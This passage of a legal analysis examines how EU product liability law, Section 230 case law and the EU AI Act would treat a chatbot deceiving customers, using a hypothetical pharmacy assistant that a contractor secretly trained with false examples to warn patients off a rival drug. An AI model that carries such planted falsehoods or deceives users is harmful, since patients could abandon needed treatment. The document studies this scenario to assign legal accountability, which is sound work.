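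The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. A claimant would therefore be better off asking for the training examples about blood-pressure drugs than for the whole training set. The order covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the contractor has kept the files, the claimant may need to sue the contractor as well, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

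If the pharmacy fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. It must also presume this if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A planted falsehood does not fit this last category well, because the assistant appears to work perfectly.

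Courts must presume that a defect caused the damage once the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it. Strokes are a typical result of stopping blood-pressure treatment, so the presumption could help a victim who, like the American claimant, can show only a one-in-three chance that stopping the drug caused the stroke. In the EU, the pharmacy would have to rebut the presumption and would certainly cite the same figure. National courts will have to decide whether a statistic about patients in general is enough to rebut it. The victim would probably still need to show that they saw the warning and stopped the drug because of it.

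A further presumption applies when a defect or causal link remains excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or causal link is likely, and need not explain how the AI system works. The pharmacy may rebut this presumption too.

DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, objected that the German bill went further on the burden of proof than the directive required and would create disproportionate bureaucracy. The government estimated that the disclosure rules would cost companies only about 26,000 euros a year in total, which suggests it expected few cases.

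The victim has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, so the pharmacy's secrecy does not by itself use up that time. The right to sue generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Germany is ready and Austria is late

The Bundestag scheduled its vote on Germany's new product liability law for October 8, 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and passed the law that week. It takes effect on December 9 and is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989 (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Nicolas expects courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

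Austria will miss the deadline. Its consultation on a draft ended on November 12, and Januschewsky reported on December 4 that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. The delay could matter to patients because people generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has made it national law. Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where the wording allows, but a stroke victim in Vienna could still face a dispute over whether software is a product, while one in Munich would not. The Austrian victim might be able to sue the state for the delay.

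### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have covered claims based on fault, including those against companies that use an AI system without being its manufacturer. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* lists a duty to disclose evidence and rebuttable presumptions of breach and causation among its main features. National law would have decided most other questions, including which losses could be compensated.

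The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but the proposal's prospects had already looked poor. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official withdrawal to October 6, 2025.

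The customer who overpaid probably lost little by this. The proposal would have made some existing claims easier to prove but would not have created a new right to compensation for lost money. Its disclosure duty was limited to high-risk AI systems. Its presumption of causation covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the system's output, so the customer would still have had to prove that the output caused the loss. In the pharmacy's case, nobody could seriously dispute the link between fault and output once the instructions to the contractor came to light.

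The withdrawal matters more to people whose losses product liability does not cover and who cannot see how a system reached its result, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program. They now depend on national rules of evidence, which differ between countries.

Some members of the European Parliament want to try again to pass an AI liability directive. In an October 2026 interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported later that month that the parliament's centrist groups are divided. A Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house. That example supports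 product liability, which the EU has now extended to AI, more than it supports a second directive.

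## What platform immunity covers

In the United States, an otherwise sound claim can fail if Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects the defendant. Congress passed this statute in 1996, mainly to protect online services from lawsuits over what their users post. If someone lies about a neighbour on Facebook, for example, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Meta. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers. The statute is unlikely to protect a company that made its chatbot deceive people, but it could well protect one that hosted or distributed the chatbot without knowing about the deception.

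### The three conditions

Under Section 230(c)(1), a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a federal court in California divided this rule into three conditions, all of which the defendant has to establish:

- The defendant provides an "interactive computer service", which can be almost any service that gives several users access to a server.
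- The information came from "another information content provider".
- The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

The second condition matters most for generated text. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", a service that helps a user write something unlawful can lose its protection even if the user had the idea.

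The third condition depends on what the defendant allegedly did wrong. Section 230 bars a claim that would require a service to monitor other people's content, but not a claim about the service's own promises. It would not stop the FTC from suing a company that advertised its chatbot as accurate while training it to give false answers. The statute also has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and intellectual property, but none for defamation or state consumer law.

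### Contributing to what makes content unlawful

The leading case on helping to develop content is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Roommates.com matched people with spare rooms to people who needed one. Subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, choosing from answers the site had written, and the site used those answers to decide which listings to show. The court held that the site had helped develop content that allegedly broke housing discrimination law, so Section 230 did not protect that part of the service. The site kept its protection for what users typed into a blank comments box.

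Under the court's test, a service helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting a user's spelling does not count, but deleting words can. In the court's example, an editor removes the word "not" from a user's statement that a named person did not steal an artwork, which makes the statement defamatory. By the same reasoning, a company could lose its protection if its filter silently removed the part of an answer that kept the rest from being false.

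### Advertisements written with AI

The rulings closest to a chatbot case are about Meta's advertising tools. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over advertisements that used his name and image to promote fraudulent investments. He alleges that scammers supplied the raw material and that Meta's software recombined it and used generative AI to make the advertisements more appealing. In June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss Forrest's claims for negligence and misuse of his identity. Meta said its tools were neutral, but Pitts considered this a factual dispute he could not resolve so early in the case.

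On August 10, 2026, Pitts found that Meta had destroyed essential data or allowed it to be erased, and called this gross negligence, according to B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026). Forrest wanted to use the data to show how Meta's tools had changed the advertisements, so the evidence may never be complete. Meta was expected to argue for immunity again at a hearing by the end of the year.

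The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* followed advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to investment groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a Chinese company that ended up nearly worthless. According to the complaint, the scammers used Meta's tools to make at least 86 variations of advertisements impersonating Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist. One of the tools, Advantage+ Creative, writes new text based on an advertiser's idea.

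The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Richard Seeborg's order of March 24, 2026. Seeborg described a test in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool for an advertisement about 10% weekly returns. The tool also produced one offering people living paycheck to paycheck a steady income through a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such language without the scammers' inspiration, but he called it "still the creation of Meta". He let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud proceed.

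Meta also argued that it did not know what the advertisements said, because it relied heavily on software to review them. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that Meta had only general knowledge of fraud on its platforms and that the ruling penalises a company for automated review. Her objection is a good one for a company that screens millions of other people's advertisements, but it would not help a pharmacy that had ordered the false statement itself.

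Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* on June 11, because a federal statute bars many state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying securities. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, explains that the plaintiffs' own theory brought their case under that statute, because if Meta had helped write the advertisements, they were suing over Meta's false statements to investors. The dismissal did not reverse Seeborg's reasoning on Section 230, but no appeals court has reviewed it and other judges need not follow it.

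Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call it unprecedented to treat a platform as the creator of an advertisement that a customer generated with its AI tool. They point out that under the Lanham Act, a company that contributed to a false advertisement would be liable only if it knew customers were using its tool for false advertising, while a creator could be liable without that knowledge.

On the same day as the first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), in which financial professionals alleged that Meta had helped spread scam advertisements showing their faces. These plaintiffs blamed Meta's targeting algorithms and did not allege that its AI had written anything. Seeborg held that the algorithms were neutral tools, so Section 230 applied. He allowed them to amend their complaint, and Meta invoked Section 230 again in August, according to *Meta invokes Section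 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Recommendations and moderation

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers algorithms that only choose among other people's posts. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and some neighbouring states, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression and so was not covered. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) explains that two other appeals courts had protected recommendations in 2019. It also discusses *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a California federal court held that a website does not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts.

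This disagreement could matter when a chatbot deceives people by choosing what to quote. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant quoted real customer reviews of the generic word for word but included only the complaints. A court that followed *Anderson* might treat the selection as the pharmacy's own expression, while other courts might accept a Section 230 defence to claims about what the reviews said. A regulator could try to avoid the dispute by suing over the pharmacy's own implied claim that the reviews were representative.

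### Whether a chatbot's answer is someone else's information

*Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. Crowell & Moring still described the issue as undecided in August. Courts have not yet had to decide it, partly because Google did not raise Section 230 when it moved to dismiss Starbuck's suit. A suit by three Tennessee teenagers over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs could require a decision, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026).

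The argument for protection is that a chatbot's answers depend on other people's material, since its model learned from text that other people wrote and it answers only when a user asks. Baran and colleagues compare generative tools to the neutral tools that courts already protect, because both work the same way whether or not the user has a lawful purpose. Jess Miers, a law professor quoted in Brown's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately circumvents reasonable safeguards to get a harmful answer.

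Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as co-creators. That might not protect the company, because Section 230 also counts anyone responsible "in part" for developing the information as a content provider. Miers thinks that chatbot companies fall outside Section 230 and will eventually need a new kind of immunity designed for shared authorship.

Baughman argues that a chatbot's output is not someone else's just because it rearranges existing text. She borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build their sentences from words they have read or heard, yet are still liable for defamation. In Wolf River Electric's case, the false claim about the company allegedly appeared nowhere on the internet before Google's AI produced it. Volokh also warns that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue, because no human author exists.

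Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that it would not protect ChatGPT. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Neither remark binds a court, but Cox's reading fits the statute's definition of a content provider.

The case against protection seems stronger, except when a chatbot reproduces an identifiable source. If it accurately quotes a newspaper's false report, the newspaper provided the information. The argument for protection is weakest for selective deception, where a company chose the falsehood and put it into the training examples or the instructions. Volokh's concern about a missing author also matters less in that case, because the victim can sue whoever ordered the lie.

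If a company defends its chatbot's answers as its own speech, protected by the First Amendment, it will find it harder to argue that those answers are someone else's information. After an August 2026 ruling on social-media feeds, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that features generating new content might get neither First Amendment protection nor platform immunity.

### A defence that no longer prevents a trial

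Section 230 has also become less useful to defendants in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) concerned thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addiction and fail to protect young users. The trial judge had allowed many of the claims to proceed despite Section 230, and Meta appealed immediately.

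A defendant normally has to wait until a case ends before appealing. Courts make an exception for immunity from suit, a right not to face trial, because an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect it. On August 10 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability, so Meta would lose none of the statute's protection by waiting for a final judgment to appeal.

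Meta had pointed to Section 230's provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The court thought this provision only established that Section 230 overrides such laws. It noted that Congress had used much more explicit wording in statutes that do grant immunity from suit. Another appeals court had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that Section 230's main benefit was ending bad cases early. Many websites would rather delete a lawful post than pay for years of litigation over it. He quotes the Ninth Circuit's own warning in *Roommates.com* that, without early dismissal, websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, adds that the burden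 falls on services with less money than Meta.

These critics are right about the cost, but a trial judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. If the judge refuses, the defendant now needs the judge's permission to appeal immediately. This could be expensive for an innocent host accused of helping to build a deceptive chatbot. Under *Forrest*, a factual dispute about who contributed what is enough to keep the case going, and the host might have to hand over its records before it can win.

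### The companies behind the pharmacy's assistant

The contractor wrote the false training examples, so it is responsible at least in part for creating the warning, and Section 230 should not protect it. The pharmacy ordered the warning, so it cannot plausibly call the warning someone else's information just because the contractor wrote the examples.

The pharmacy would have a better argument if a rival had secretly paid the contractor to plant the falsehood. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal court protected America Online (AOL) from a suit over a gossip column, although AOL had paid the columnist and advertised his work. Like AOL, the sabotaged pharmacy would have paid for content without asking for the false part. But AOL carried the column under its author's name, while the pharmacy offers the assistant as its own service and the assistant composes new sentences. Courts have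 not settled which difference matters more.

The cloud company has the strongest claim to protection. It rents out servers, the pharmacy and the contractor supplied the assistant, and a defamation suit over the warning would treat the cloud company as the warning's publisher. Running a customer's program adds nothing to what makes the warning false, which answers a plaintiff who objects that the company's computers generated it. Microsoft could make a similar argument about DeepSeek's model on Azure, though it would be less convincing because Microsoft chose to offer that model. DeepSeek could not make this argument if it had trained the slant into the model itself.

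Notifying the cloud company of the deception would probably not end its protection. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man complained repeatedly to AOL about false posts that gave his phone number, and a federal appeals court still held that Section 230 protected AOL. A detailed letter from the generic's maker might help prove fault under defamation law, but Section 230 could still defeat the claim. The protection would be less secure if the cloud company took part in the deception. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), an appeals court denied this protection to a marketing company that had advised other businesses on the content of their fake news sites.

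A website that distributes model files also has a strong claim to immunity, because its users upload the files. Courts have applied Section 230 to app stores for similar reasons. If the contractor published the altered model on such a site, the site could argue that the contractor provided the falsehood.

The site's position would be worse if it had helped the contractor develop the model. In *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), an appeals court let the government's case proceed because EZ Lynk had allegedly worked with the creators of software that disabled vehicles' emissions controls. Drivers could get the software through EZ Lynk, which *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes as a type of app store.

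A company that lets customers build their own assistants has a weaker claim to immunity than the cloud company or the distribution site, because its own model usually writes the answers. Suppose the pharmacy had built its assistant this way and typed in the false warning. If the assistant only repeated the pharmacy's sentence, the pharmacy would have provided the information. But if the model added that doctors had linked the drug to hundreds of deaths, the service would have generated a new falsehood, as Meta's tool allegedly did in *Bouck*. The company could argue that its model follows every customer's instructions in the same way, but Seeborg rejected a similar argument from Meta.

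### The EU hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects hosts. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for information it stores at a customer's request if it does not actually know that the information is illegal. For damages claims, it must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge, it keeps the exemption only if it promptly removes the information or blocks access to it.

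Hosts do not have to search everything they store, but they must give people a way to report illegal content. A report counts as giving the host knowledge of that content if a careful host could recognise from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A letter with saved conversations and a medicines regulator's findings on the drug might meet this standard, but a letter complaining only that the pharmacy's assistant was unfair probably would not.

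The cloud company would then have to act, although it could not simply delete one sentence from a trained model. It could disconnect the assistant or make the pharmacy block answers about the drug. If it did nothing, it would lose the exemption, but the generic's maker would still need a separate legal basis for holding the cloud company liable. The exemption does not prevent a court from ordering a host to stop an infringement.

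The exemption does not cover a company's own content, so it would not protect the pharmacy's false claims. It would probably not protect Google's AI summaries either if other courts follow the Munich court, which treated them as Google's own statements. A service for building assistants is harder to classify. It stores the customer's instructions at the customer's request, but the assistant generates its answers only when users ask questions, and nobody asked the service to store those answers. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice also denied the hosting exemption to services that play an active role giving them knowledge or control of the content, so a service that helped the pharmacy write its instructions could lose the exemption.

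### Bills to exclude AI from Section 230

In 2023 Senator Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to deny Section 230 protection for claims involving generative AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In December 2025, senators from both parties introduced a broader bill that would repeal Section 230 after two years. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have passed either chamber.

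Brown opposes a blanket exclusion for AI because responsibility can depend on the user's request and the developer's safeguards. She also expects that some small companies would withdraw useful tools because of the legal risk. An exclusion would change little for the pharmacy or its contractor, because Section 230 probably does not protect them now. It could matter much more to cloud companies and distribution sites, which might lose their best defence against suits over falsehoods they had never seen.

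## What the EU AI Act forbids and whom it binds

The European Union's AI Act bans some deceptive AI systems, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The ban applies only if the systems cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Act's other rules mostly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, to document their models and to control the risks of particular uses. Few of these rules apply to a small contractor that retrains someone else's model to tell a lie.

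The Act came into force in August 2024, but its provisions take effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the dates when it took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for them were late.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful deceptive techniques | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
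| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI output so that software can recognise it | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems on the market before August 2 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

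### The ban on deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) forbids companies to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
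- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each condition. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. The Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, because breaking it carries the Act's highest fines.

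The Act does not define a deceptive technique. The Commission takes it to mean presenting false or misleading information that aims to deceive people, or has that effect, and that influences their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. One of its examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. The pharmacy seems to have only a weak argument that a false sentence about one drug is a statement rather than a technique. The contractor trained the assistant to give the warning to every customer who asks about the drug, and the Commission's definition requires nothing more elaborate than false information.

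It is less clear whether the ban would cover an assistant that merely left the generic out of its answers. The Commission lists misdirection (drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content) as a possible subliminal technique. But it also says that advertising is not manipulative in itself, and it is very common for a shop to talk only about its own products.

Hallucinations generally fall outside the ban. The Commission says that a system which incidentally produces false information might not be using deceptive techniques, especially if its provider has told users about its limitations and built in safeguards. But the Commission adds that the system should not be intended for or used in sensitive fields such as health, education or elections, so a pharmacy whose chatbot accidentally invented a warning could not count on this exception.

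Intent to distort behaviour satisfies the condition on objective or effect, but it is not required. Consumer law similarly allows an injunction without proof of intent. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot, built to encourage healthy habits, that urges some users to exercise without resting or drinking water. If those users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer heart attacks, the ban applies even though nobody intended this. The Commission also notes that a system can learn to deceive during training because deception improves its performance.

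A company's precautions still matter. Suppose a rival had secretly paid the contractor to plant the false warning. The effect on patients would be the same, but the Commission would also consider whether the pharmacy could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it had taken appropriate measures to prevent it. A pharmacy that had tested its assistant carefully might therefore avoid a fine under the AI Act, although a German court could still order it to stop giving the warning under consumer law.

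The Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive to interpret material distortion. An authority therefore applies much the same average-consumer test, but it may consider a specific person instead when a chatbot tailors its persuasion to that person. To make an informed decision, a person must know the available options and the risks and benefits of each. The pharmacy's assistant gives patients false information about the risk of one option, so the material distortion condition should be easy to meet.

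The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information. As under Section 5, a notice that the assistant favours the pharmacy's own products would help defend the sales pitch but not the false warning.

### Why the stroke counts and the 40 euros probably do not

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort do not normally qualify, but a stroke clearly does. The pharmacy could easily foresee a stroke, since preventing strokes is one of the main reasons people take blood-pressure drugs.

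An authority can act before anyone has a stroke, and it does not have to show that the warning caused a particular one, which was the hardest part of the American victim's lawsuit. Suppose the warning leads 3,000 patients to stop taking the drug, and 30 of them would have had a stroke within a year even if they had continued. If the drug reduces the risk by a third, stopping raises the number to 45. Nobody can tell which 15 strokes the warning caused, but it was reasonably likely to cause some.

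An overcharge of 40 euros is probably not significant harm. The number of people affected matters, and a pharmacy that overcharged 100,000 customers by that much would have taken 4 million euros. But the Commission also says that the effect on each individual should be material and significant, which makes it hard to add up many small losses into significant harm. Its example of financial harm is a chatbot offering fraudulent products that cause large losses. An assistant that persuaded a pensioner to spend their savings on worthless supplements would be closer to that example.

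The pharmacy's assistant causes both kinds of loss with the same false warning, so the ban would also protect the customer who overpaid. The harm condition would probably exclude the flight-booking assistants that favoured sponsored tickets. Consumer law has no such condition, so it is the better remedy for those cases.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Many people with high blood pressure are old, but the pharmacy's assistant gives everyone the same warning, so the Commission would apply the ban on deceptive techniques instead. If the contractor had trained the assistant to frighten only customers over 75, the ban on exploiting vulnerability might fit better.

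Unlike consumer law, Article 5 does not require a sale, so a chatbot that lies about politics can violate it if the lie leads to significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent and pushes them towards extremist views, including violence. A chatbot that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist would hardly qualify, because the falsehood is unlikely to cause a harmful decision.

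A chatbot that gave voters the wrong election date would be a harder case. It would distort their behaviour, but losing a vote is not a physical, psychological or financial injury. The Commission mentions broader harm to society mainly as something that may make these injuries worse. An authority could argue that the Act also aims to protect democracy, but a court reading the ban narrowly might reject that argument.

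### Fines and enforcement

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the European Union's AI Act, allows a company that breaks the ban to be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A large pharmacy chain could face a fine of 35 million euros, while a small online pharmacy with a turnover of 20 million euros could face at most 1.4 million.

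No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026, probably in part because member states have been slow to set up enforcement. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, that only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point for their authorities by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

The Omnibus divides supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It would therefore normally deal with ChatGPT and with Grok on X. A national authority would supervise the pharmacy's assistant, because the pharmacy did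 not develop the model behind it.

Anyone who has reason to suspect a violation may complain to the responsible authority. 高 adds that the Commission has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report them. The AI Office may not be able to investigate many complaints itself, however, since its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

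### A chatbot can say it is an AI and still lie

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it that day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

The same article requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise it. Companies that use AI must label deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, and some AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The rule on published text does not cover an assistant's private reply to a patient. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the grace period for marking ended on December 2 and that companies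 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to mark AI-generated content.

None of these duties requires an answer to be true. The pharmacy could comply with the rule on chatbots by putting "You are chatting with an AI assistant" above every conversation, even if the assistant then called the generic unsafe. Article 50 protects people from mistaking a machine for a person or a generated image for a photograph, but it does not require the company behind the machine to disclose its aims.

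The notice may even make deception easier. The Hamm court thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. If so, patients who know they are dealing with an AI may believe the false warning more readily. The Commission accepts that a chatbot can deceive people despite the notice, and that Article 5 may then apply if the harm is significant.

### When an assistant is high-risk

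The Act comes closest to a duty of accuracy in its rules for high-risk systems, which must be appropriately accurate for their purpose. Their providers must also manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and have the system assessed before selling it. A provider could hardly meet these requirements honestly for an assistant it had trained to lie about a drug.

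A system is high-risk if its intended use is on the Act's list, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Answering customers' questions about medicines is not on the list. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. For the pharmacy, the relevant products are medical devices.

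Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat individual patients. An assistant that only repeats the information in a drug's leaflet is probably not a medical device, but one that uses a patient's blood pressure and other medicines to recommend a treatment is much more likely to be. The second kind would usually need an outside assessment. The pharmacy's assistant may or may not be a medical device, depending on what the pharmacy tells customers it is for.

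That dependence on the stated purpose is a weakness when the real purpose is secret. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and the Commission observes that a manipulative aim usually does not appear there. For example, the high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a company that sells a general assistant secretly trained to mislead voters could say that influencing votes was never its intended purpose. An authority would have to persuade a court to look beyond the company's description.

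If the pharmacy's assistant is a medical device, the high-risk rules will also not apply to it until August 2, 2028. Even then, systems of a type that was already lawfully on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption is unlikely to cover the pharmacy's hidden training if the contractor adds it after that date, because it would be hard to call a new false safety warning an insignificant change. Until the rules apply, the pharmacy has to comply with medical-device law and with Article 5, which covers AI systems in every risk category.

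### Providers, deployers and the contractor

The Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider is a company that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not users pay (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*). A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for purposes other than personal, non-professional activity.

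The pharmacy is the provider because it had the assistant developed and offers it under its own name, and it is also a deployer because it uses the assistant to serve customers. It cannot avoid these roles by pointing to the contractor, since the Commission says that a company remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control. The Act would also cover a pharmacy based outside the EU if it offered the assistant to customers in the EU.

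The contractor wrote the false training examples and developed the assistant, but it may have neither role, because the pharmacy commissioned the assistant and put its own name on it. An authority could argue that the contractor also placed a system on the market by supplying it to the pharmacy. That argument would be stronger if the contractor sold ready-made assistants under its own brand than if it built this one to a single client's order.

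Article 25 can make other companies into providers, but it covers only high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it does one of the following:

- It puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

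A substantial modification is any change, large or small, that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Suppose a software company sells a certified treatment assistant, and the contractor retrains it to give the false warning. The contractor could become a provider, because Article 25 also applies to "other" third parties. The software company would no longer count as the provider of the altered version, but would normally have to give the new provider technical information and help. If the pharmacy's assistant is an ordinary shopping aid, however, retraining it to lie does not make it high-risk, and Article 25 has no effect.

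A cloud company that only rents out servers does not meet the Act's definition of a provider or deployer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that the chain of companies behind an AI system is often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign written agreements with its suppliers of models, tools and services, covering the information and help the provider needs. Companies need no such agreement for systems that are not high-risk.

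### What general-purpose model providers must do

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and can generate text, audio, images or video. Most large language models easily exceed that amount of computing.

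Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model presents a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

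The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can examine models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

None of the duties prohibits a provider from releasing a model that is wrong about one subject. DeepSeek could document its model fully and still leave its false answers about Liu Xiaobo in place. The duties on systemic risk go somewhat further. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show compliance, lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. But the code addresses large-scale manipulation, and a false warning about one drug from one shop's assistant would probably be far too small to count.

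### The one-third threshold

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become a model provider itself. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original.

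A standard approximation shows how much training this requires:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

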